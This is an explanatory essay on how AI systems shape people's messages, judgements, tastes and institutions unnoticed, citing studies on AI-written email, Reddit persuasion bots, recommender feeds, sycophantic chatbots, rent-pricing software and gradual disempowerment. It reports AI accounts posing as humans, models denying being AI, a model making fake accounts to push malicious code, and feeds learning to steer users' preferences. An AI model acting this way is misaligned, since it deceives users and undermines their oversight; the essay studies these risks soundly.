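The board of the farming cooperative receives a report with an analyst's name on it and never sees the agent, so it will naturally assume that the analyst decided how to measure productivity and had reasons for the decision. The manager's staff make the same assumption about the invitation to the boat trip. People in this position don't know to ask whether an AI influenced the result. They also tend to attribute what others write and do to character and opinions, and to make too little allowance for the situation.

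Edward Jones and Victor Harris demonstrated this tendency in 1967 with essays about Fidel Castro. They told some readers that an instructor had assigned the writer's side. These readers still rated the writers of pro-Castro essays as more favourable to Castro, at about 44 on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 23 for the writers of anti-Castro essays. The gap was about twice as wide among readers who believed that the writers had chosen their side, so people only partly allowed for the assignment. A convincing defence of Castro may be weak evidence that the writer likes him, which would justify part of the gap. But these readers knew about the assignment, whereas someone who reads an AI-written message usually doesn't know that an AI was involved.

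### Who wrote the email

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar on what recipients assume about how a message was written. In the first, 647 American adults imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four. Zhu and Molnar told some participants that Alex had written every word, others that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged, and others that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about the email's origin, as in ordinary life.

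Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score where 0 is the average for all participants.

| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about who wrote the email judged Alex as favourably as people who believed that Alex had written it. People who were certain that an AI wrote it scored Alex 1.33 points lower, while the margin of error allows for a drop of at most 0.08 points among those who knew nothing. If suspicion lowers the score in proportion to how likely AI authorship seems, those who knew nothing rated Alex as if the chance of AI authorship was 6% or less. By the same calculation, people who had just read that the email could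 have been written by either Alex or an AI rated Alex as if the chance was about 19%.

Their assumption may have been reasonable at the time. In November 2024, 46% of participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the past two weeks, but on average they had done so on only about two of those 14 days. Most emails were probably still written by humans. The assumption becomes less safe as more people use these tools, and participants underestimated how many already did, guessing that 34% of their friends, relatives and colleagues had ever used AI for a message. Using AI themselves didn't make participants more suspicious either. Molnar writes in The Conversation that heavy users, light users and non-users formed essentially the same impressions when nobody mentioned AI.

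Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and got the same results. This time participants also estimated how much effort the sender had put in and how well the message reflected the sender's feelings. Lower estimates of both accounted for the whole penalty when people knew a chatbot had written the message. When they didn't know how it was written, they assumed as much mental effort as they did for a human-written message. A long, thoughtful apology used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had spent time on it, and people still treat it that way.

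Recipients judge Alex's character from the message whether or not they know about the chatbot. If they don't know, they think Alex is thoughtful. The University of Michigan's *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2026) points out that if they do know, they tend to think Alex was lazy rather than short of time. A more cautious recipient would conclude that the message reveals little about Alex either way. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that people are partly this cautious, because they treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. In that case, a label would reduce both the credit people get for an apology and the blame they get for an angry accusation.

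Zhu and Molnar's participants had nothing at stake, and every message came entirely from a chatbot. Real employers may be warier, and Molnar plans to test whether high stakes make people more suspicious.

Suspecting AI can also lead people to misjudge human writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment with real Airbnb profiles, all written by people, in which readers trusted hosts less when the profiles were labelled as written with an AI writing assistant. Crisis-line counsellors can face the same distrust. *Are you an AI?* (2026) reports that people rate messages less favourably when they suspect AI, even if they are wrong. Counsellors who acknowledged a client's doubts and offered reassurance had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject.

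### What readers infer about the writer

Alex contributed nothing to the emails, but people who write with AI usually supply at least the opinion. Röttger and colleagues measured how AI changes readers' impressions of such writing. Across their experiments, 2,939 British adults wrote about political proposals with and without AI. In the main experiment, 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities of the text and its writer, without knowing that AI had helped with any of the paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs included the writers' edits, and the main analysis left out any that the writer liked less than the paragraph they had written alone.

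AI assistance changed readers' impressions of writers on all 29 qualities. Writers seemed more extreme, more hopeful and less angry, and their perceived confidence rose by 7.8 points out of 100. The odds that a reader placed the writer in a higher educational bracket were 5.3 times as high with AI assistance. At that ratio, if readers would place 30% of writers above a given level of education without AI assistance, they would place about 69% above it with AI assistance.

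AI also made confident and unconfident writers harder to tell apart. It made people whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident look 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for people who already seemed confident. Suppose the manager asks two colleagues whether the outing should go ahead. One is sure and the other has serious doubts, but both use an assistant to reply. She may receive two confident emails and conclude that they are equally sure.

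These impressions affected what readers did. In one follow-up, 802 readers each received 20p and decided how much to send to a paragraph's author. The researchers said they would triple whatever a reader sent, and that the author could then return some of it, so sending more meant trusting the author more. Readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. In another follow-up with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs were 1.4 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale.

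Both advantages were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion caused them. But AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the extra trust may come from readers preferring a polished paragraph to a clumsy one.

"Distortion" here means a difference from the impression the writer's own paragraph gave, but a clumsy paragraph can also mislead readers. Someone with well-informed views and poor written English may get a fairer hearing with AI's help. This doesn't justify AI making people's opinions seem more extreme, which most writers said they didn't want.

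Developers could reduce this exaggeration, but apparently not without losing some of the other effects. The software that picked less exaggerated versions also removed about 27% of the gain in confidence and 17% of the gain in apparent knowledge. This is partly because readers who thought a writer was confident also tended to think the writer's opinion was extreme (a correlation of 0.60), so it may be hard to make someone sound surer without making them sound more radical.

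### Accounts that pass for people

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Over four months, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI systems join in, using accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. According to The Decoder, the systems posted 1,783 comments, and the most successful version changed people's minds 18% of the time. That version adapted its arguments to each person, using what another AI system had found in the person's profile. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* gives the researchers' estimate that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. If 18% is six times the human rate, people succeeded about 3% of the time.

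Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* mentions accounts that posed as a male rape victim who played down the trauma, a domestic violence counsellor, and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Readers can assess a logical argument without knowing who made it. But a counsellor's view of which women are most vulnerable gets its weight from years of meeting such women, and the AI behind the account had no such experience.

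The experiment can't show how much the invented lives contributed, because none of the comments disclosed that an AI had written them. The comments may have persuaded people mostly through good arguments. The researchers also didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, so the comparison with people is rough. It is clearer that the accounts passed as human, since users didn't notice them and the moderators found out from the researchers.

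The moderators called the experiment "unauthorized" in a statement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and undisclosed AI comments broke its rules. The moderators also objected that the researchers had started personalising the arguments without another ethical review. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same kind of persuasion with a simulated version of the forum.

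The researchers admitted breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They needed secrecy to test whether people would notice the AI accounts, but that doesn't explain why one account had to pose as a rape victim, or why the researchers couldn't have asked the moderators first. The university's ethics committee issued a formal warning and said it would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

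Asking a suspicious account whether it is an AI may not help much, and people often don't ask directly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say if they were unsure whether they were talking to an AI, for example in a customer service chat or on a dating app. The institute's *RealityTest* reports that only 31% of the participants' questions were direct. Some participants instead asked whether the other person was married, suggested a video call or requested a cupcake recipe. They were particularly reluctant to ask directly on dating apps, presumably because the question would insult a real person.

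The institute then asked AI models such questions. When people asked directly, 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models, and seven claimed to be human when the task rewarded it, even though nobody had told them what to say.

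People can't reliably tell from the conversation that an AI took part, either. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a test in which judges chatted with a person and an AI system and decided which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona, and much less often when it didn't. A financial incentive to be careful may not be enough. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes games in which 16,000 people had a reason to keep information from an AI, and calls the systems "superhuman" at getting it out of them.

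An AI system may also invent people without anyone asking it to. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer did so under its own identity, but Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos created fake accounts to urge a real developer to accept malicious code.

### What a signature shows

An approval looks the same whether or not anybody thought about it. Suppose the manager's director has to approve the outing, and the assistant writes a page explaining why the boat is good value. The director reads it between meetings and signs. The finance department sees two names on the form and assumes that two people separately judged the boat worth the money.

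How much the director's signature adds depends on how the director reached the decision. Suppose 70% of the assistant's proposals are good value, and a careful director approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of every 100 proposals, the director approves 63 good ones and 6 bad ones, so an approved proposal has a 91% chance of being good value. If the director signs everything, the chance stays at 70%. The finance department can't tell from one form which kind of director it has, but it could from a year of forms, because a careful director would refuse about 31% of the proposals.

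*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. A teacher who sends AI-written feedback also speaks for the school. Parents will take the feedback as the teacher's assessment of their child, and the teacher will have to defend it.

If something goes wrong, the person who signed is the obvious person to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this is sometimes unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who nominally supervises an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. In one of Elish's examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought a valve had closed because a light on their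 panel had gone out. The light showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, but much of the blame still fell on the operators.

In a 2023 New York court case, Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document that cited them. LoDuca hadn't read the decisions and didn't know how Schwartz had found them. The airline's lawyers and the judge expected a lawyer who cites a case to have read it, and they discovered the problem only when they couldn't find the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers had kept defending the citations after others questioned them.

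The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The same principle could apply to any approval, so that whoever signs is responsible for the decision, whatever influenced it. This would give people a reason to check before they sign, and give anyone harmed someone to hold responsible. Nobody would have to establish whether the AI changed the decision, which is usually impossible in a single case. LoDuca could have looked up the cases in minutes, so it was fair to expect him to.

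The principle is harder to apply to the analysts in the farm trial, who put their names to choices that their agent had favoured. They could have checked every line of code without finding a mistake. It is harder still to apply to someone who must approve a hundred recommendations an hour and gets into trouble for refusing them. Holding that person responsible is unlikely to improve the decisions unless whoever designed the job and supplied the system is held responsible too.

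It may be fair to hold the signer responsible, but the signature doesn't explain why the decision turned out as it did. If the cooperative's board distrusts its report, it may hire a second analyst to redo the work, who may well use the same agent. The agent tends to make the same choices each time, so the board could then have two signed reports that agree, and would probably take the agreement as confirmation.

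## How AI-shaped trends come to look natural

The cooperative's board could at least hire an analyst who works without AI and compare the two reports. That check gets harder as more people use the same systems, because there may be nobody left whose decisions AI hasn't affected.

Suppose 10,000 offices in one region book a summer outing every year, and the share choosing a boat rises from 20% one year to 32% the next. If the boat-hire company asks its customers why they chose a boat, they will give sincere reasons, such as the hot weather, a friend's recommendation or a boat fitting their budget. But budgets and friends' recommendations were good reasons the year before too, when 1,200 fewer offices booked boats. No customer can explain the rise, because each made only one booking and the rise appears only in the total.

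The company could instead compare offices that used an AI assistant with offices that didn't. Suppose half of them used one, and 36% of those booked a boat, compared with 28% of the rest. The assistants appear to have added 8 percentage points. But they may also have affected the offices that didn't use them. Staff there have heard about other people's boat trips, the company has bought a second boat and is advertising it, and the museum has stopped offering group tours because so few offices asked for them. If AI caused the whole rise, directly or through these changes, it raised bookings among the assistants' users by 16 points, twice what the comparison shows. Comparing this year with last year would capture the whole rise, but it would also credit AI with any effect of the hot weather. The problem gets worse as AI's influence grows, because fewer people remain unaffected and can serve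 as a comparison.

### Steering that nobody planned

A trend like this doesn't need anyone who wanted it. Many systems learn from how people react to them. A feed learns from clicks and viewing time, for instance, and a chatbot from users' ratings. If their developers care about results over several days, they train the system to make this sum as large as possible:

r(x₁, u₁) + r(x₂, u₂) + … + r(xₙ, uₙ)

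Here x₁ is what the system shows on the first day, u₁ is what the user wants that day, and r is the resulting engagement or approval. If people's wants never changed, the system could do no better than to serve them. But what people see today affects what they want tomorrow, so u₂ depends on x₁. The system can therefore increase total r by choosing today's content for its effect on tomorrow's wants.

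Suppose a feed shows someone one video a day for two days, and that person would currently watch a gardening video for 6 minutes or a political argument for 4. If the feed shows gardening on both days, it gets 12 minutes of viewing. If it shows an argument first, it gets only 4 minutes that day, but the viewer comes back annoyed and curious the next day and watches another argument for 10. The total is 14 minutes, so the feed gets more viewing by changing the viewer's tastes than by satisfying them. With their original tastes, the viewer would have watched the two arguments for only 8 minutes.

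A feed optimised for one day of viewing would show gardening both times, because 6 minutes is more than 4. Over a longer period, smaller changes in taste become worthwhile. The new taste has to bring in more than 8 minutes a day to make up for the poor start within two days, but only about 6.1 minutes a day to do so within 30.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a system that predicts users' clicks can improve its performance. It can get better at predicting, or it can make its users easier to predict, which it may do by changing their interests or driving some of them away. Inflammatory articles, for example, may put off moderate readers and attract those with extreme views, and this may show up as an improvement in the system's performance.

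A very small experiment tested whether a program would influence outcomes to make them easier to predict. The program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for both if guesses don't affect the numbers. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero next time. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on one number and removes the whole variance of the other, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

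Programs with standard training passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of training, which runs several copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this layer, programs often learned the false guess, although nobody had changed their goal. Standard training never connected a guess with its later effects, but the second layer could favour copies that had made their own task easier. A company does something similar when it runs ten versions of an app for a month and keeps the one whose users came back most often.

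In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could shift as they used a feed. The researchers scored each feed by its engagement and by how well its content suited both the tastes users had started with and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Feed | Engagement | Fit with initial tastes | Fit with tastes under a random feed |
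|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans further ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the content had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The feed that planned only one step ahead pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The penalty worked much better, but it reduced engagement by 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

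A poor fit with initial tastes isn't always bad. If a feed gave somebody a lasting love of opera, that would be a loss by this measure. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want to freeze people's preferences, and they use a random feed as a rough guide to how tastes would have changed anyway. They also designed the simulated users so that some tastes were more profitable than others. So the results show that a system can learn to steer people without being told to, but not how often real systems do.

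### Approval for agreeing

A chatbot can win approval by agreeing with its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

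The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

People rated flattering and critical systems as equally objective, and in their own words they often called the flattering ones "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, flattery had a greater effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

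The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves. In Schwardmann's experiment, mildly flattering advice still moved people away from their first leanings, so agreeable chatbots may not all harden opinions. Either way, users prefer flattery, and developers who train models on users' ratings will tend to get more of it. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. Someone in a quarrel with a flattered user would see only that the user won't apologise, and would probably blame the user's character.

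Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* and found that a small share had severe potential to distort users' beliefs or actions. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief that the chatbot had confirmed, or regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600.

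At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of the first kind and 18,000 of the second. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who never realise what happened, or never come back to complain, leave no sign. But the true rates could also be lower, because another language model sorted the conversations. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 4,000, about half of the belief cases would be false alarms.

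The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief were also rated above average, but those with signs of a distorted action were rated much lower. Some people had sent a chatbot's words to a partner or relative and regretted it at once. One summary of their complaints reads, "It wasn't me." People whom a chatbot had convinced of a conspiracy mostly went on believing it, and some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes. The low ratings for actions are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as a sign of distortion. Still, a company that relied on ratings would receive complaints about messages people regretted and approval for conversations that left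 people with false beliefs.

Companies often train AI models using a preference model, which scores possible replies, rather than raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from up to 32 did not make this behaviour much more or less common, so the preference model gave little protection against it.

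Among conversations that users rated, those with the potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic ran the system and had half a million conversations to study, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish what caused the increase. The company released new models around the time of the sharpest rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

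### What remains after the algorithm is off

An experiment on the social network X shows how a feed can affect people's views without them switching political sides. In 2023, X let users choose between a feed selected by its algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About three-quarters of the 4,965 who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

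| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed on algorithm | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching X's algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, but switching it off had almost no effect. The group that switched it off was large enough for a reversal of the same size to show up. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. A user who checked whether X had changed her politics by asking herself which party she supported would probably conclude that it hadn't.

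Gauthier and colleagues think new follows help explain the difference. The algorithm showed people conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. By the end of the study, people who had been given the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed without it. A user who then turned the algorithm off would see only accounts she had chosen to follow. She might well take that feed as a record of her own tastes, although the algorithm had introduced her to some of the accounts.

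This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) goes too far when it says that the effects "are shown to persist" after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, but never on and then off for the same person. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that affect how they react. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference in how the two groups reacted, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality could still explain some of it. After seven weeks, the people newly on the algorithm held much the same views as those who had been on it from the start. A lasting influence would produce that pattern, but other differences between the groups might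 too.

The experiment also can't show whether anyone intended the lean. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed, and liberal posts 3% more often. It also strongly favoured popular posts and cut posts from news organisations by 58%. A system built only to hold people's attention might do all of this. According to Gauthier and colleagues, an earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

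Until then, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their attitudes or polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this experiment only tested switching an algorithm off, which made no difference on X either.

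That is a fair point, but it makes such results hard to use as evidence. If switching off an algorithm changes nothing, the algorithm may have had a lasting influence or none at all. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving an algorithm to people who had never used one and later taking it away from a random half of them.

Researchers also dispute what the Meta experiment compared. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a letter to *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, while the experiment was running. The comparison was still fair for those months, because researchers had randomly assigned people to the two feeds and both groups lived through the same period. But if Bagchi and colleagues are right, the result may not apply to the usual feed that people had before or after the change. Gauthier and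 colleagues mention the same risk in their study, since a platform can alter its algorithm at any time without telling researchers.

### Rents that rise together

Tenants usually blame a rent increase on the market, which is reasonable if other buildings are charging more too. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. When the US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, it said RealPage had about 80% of the market for such software. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rents and leases, and that the software used this information to recommend prices to all of them.

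According to the complaint, RealPage also made it easier to accept a recommendation than to refuse it. The software had an "auto accept" function that made the recommended price the default, and RealPage's pricing advisers monitored whether landlords complied. In its later case against six large landlords, the Justice Department alleged that one of them, Greystar, had given a competitor its standard auto-accept settings, including the daily and weekly limits. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) adds that the software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the ordinary model and tended to push rents up.

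The same document explains the settlement the department proposed in November 2025. RealPage may not prevent or hinder landlords from rejecting or overriding a recommended price. Each landlord must set their own conditions for accepting prices automatically, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and cuts. RealPage also generally may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any such data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old.

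RealPage disputes the account of what its software did. In National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, says that the private data included actual rents, which are typically lower than advertised ones, and that using them led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". This could be true, since a landlord who knows only the advertised rents may set rents too high. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) doesn't settle the question, because the two sides agreed to it without a trial or any admission.

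It would also be hard to tell from rents alone whether pricing software had raised them. Suppose that landlords with the software own 60% of the flats in a city, and that it makes them charge 5% more than they otherwise would. The other landlords don't use it, but they match the average increase. The average first rises by 3%. When the others follow, it rises again, and this continues until everyone charges 5% more. A researcher who compared the two groups of landlords would then find no difference between them, and a tenant who shopped around would find that the higher rent was the going rate. Dozens of tenants sued RealPage, which sells such software, but according to ProPublica, this was after its journalists had investigated the software in 2022.

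### Whether coding agents make research more alike

Scientists often trust a finding more when teams reach it independently. But those teams may now all be using an AI agent that makes the same choices each time, as the one in the farm trial usually did.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this by having Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex analyse whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using identical data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. The agents did not settle on one standard method. Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar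 to the human ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, but trying many versions within a run doesn't by itself make the runs different from each other. Codex, for example, used the same basic type of statistical model in 95% of its runs. When the agents combined several survey questions into one measure of support for social policy, both differed from the human results in the same direction, apparently because they chose a more uniform set of questions. The contrast with the farm trial may be partly because its agent had to settle on one option for each choice, whereas these agents could report dozens of versions. These agents could also search the web, and may have found the human teams' published work.

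The agents' conclusions were easier to change than their estimates. Without special instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of runs. When the researchers told it to look for results in favour, that rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. It reached these conclusions mainly by leaving out the rule for deciding which results would count as support. If many teams gave their agents such an instruction, someone who read only the conclusions would see a consensus forming. They would have to check the estimates to notice that these had not shifted with the conclusions.

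Human researchers do this too. Among the 73 teams, the share of test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. A reanalysis also linked researchers' views on immigration to their methods and conclusions. The agents did better than people on that test. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave them an anti-immigration outlook, the agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions stayed the same.

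### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies through changes like these, without any AI system seizing power. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, summarise the argument. As AI becomes better than people at more kinds of work, including making culture, it takes over their roles in the economy and other important systems. People are then less able to keep those systems in line with their values.

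Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers and taxpayers. An employer has to listen to staff who can strike, but no longer has to if AI agents do the work. People can lose this influence without anyone intending it, because each company replaces workers to save money and each decision looks like an ordinary business choice.

Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people who work with AI compete with people who work without it. If the first group wins because it is faster or more capable, and its work reflects the AI's tendencies more than its members' values, important work could drift away from what people want even though people are still doing it. The farm trial was a small version of this, because the agent improved the analysts' work but also steered it.

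People would still own the companies and elect the governments. As long as they knew what they wanted and could see what was happening, they could tell their AI systems to change course if they disliked where things were going, and a well-behaved system might even warn them. This protection is weaker if the same systems have changed what people want, as in the example of the two-day feed, because people would then sincerely approve. It also assumes that owners are free to act alone. A company that went back to slower human analysts might lose its customers to competitors that didn't.

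Cultures have always drifted. Printing and television changed what people wanted and believed, and few would say humanity lost control as a result. But people still had to write the books and run the stations, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens when that work no longer needs people. In the RealPage case, the drift was corrected. Journalists investigated, tenants sued, and prosecutors obtained internal documents and negotiated new rules. That took about three years, and landlords could have managed without the software throughout. Correcting a system that a whole economy depended on would be much harder.

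Perhaps the theory's greatest difficulty is saying what would count against it. Its supporters can treat unhappiness with AI-run institutions as a sign of lost control, and happiness with them as a sign that AI has shaped people's wishes. Researchers could still test the theory by checking whether institutions change course when people object, including people who have had little contact with AI, or whether organisations can function with their AI systems switched off. The conversation study measured neither because it looked at single conversations, the great majority of which showed no sign of serious distortion. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat every loss of skill as a loss of control. In their example, somebody who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go wherever they like.

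## What warnings, labels, records and laws change

People can object to an influence only after they notice it, so most proposed remedies try to help them notice. That may not be enough, since defaults still influenced people who knew about them, and warning writers about biased autocomplete did not stop their opinions from shifting.

Any remedy should be judged on both whether it raises recognition and whether it raises resistance, since it can do one without the other. If a reminder to compare prices leads the office manager to book the museum, and she never suspects her assistant, her resistance has risen but her recognition hasn't. More resistance isn't always better, because a manager who ignores everything her assistant suggests avoids its bias but also loses its good advice.

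### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They told the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a banner with a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

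The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of the group without a label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Sees the chatbot as objective | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likely to use it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
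| Thinks they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willing to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but none of the changes in the bottom two rows of the table was statistically significant. People warned that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong still felt about as right as everyone else.

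Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but their results support that description less clearly than the paper's title suggests. The fuller warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by almost as much, 0.09. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.09 would take about 2,000 people per group, and each group had about 650. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, and both flattery warnings could plausibly have reduced people's sense of being right by that much. The result for making amends is firmer, at least for the fuller warning, which is unlikely to have raised people's willingness to make amends by more than 0.09.

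So a small benefit is possible, but most of the flattery's effect would remain. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, users of a flattering chatbot and users of a critical one differed by about one point on a seven-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the most optimistic reading of the new experiment is a reduction of 0.3 points. This comparison is rough because everyone in the new experiment used the flattering chatbot.

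### An alert at the moment of choice

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active warning, an animated dog beside the chat that barks when a separate AI system judges that the chatbot is manipulating the user.

The researchers asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. They had instructed the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic at ten set points. For example, it paid hollow compliments or claimed to remember the smell of the bread. It also called one hotel "a boutique gem" but gave a cheaper, better-rated hotel nearby one plain sentence. After each tactic, participants made a choice, and the researchers recorded whether they took the option the chatbot favoured. Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative.

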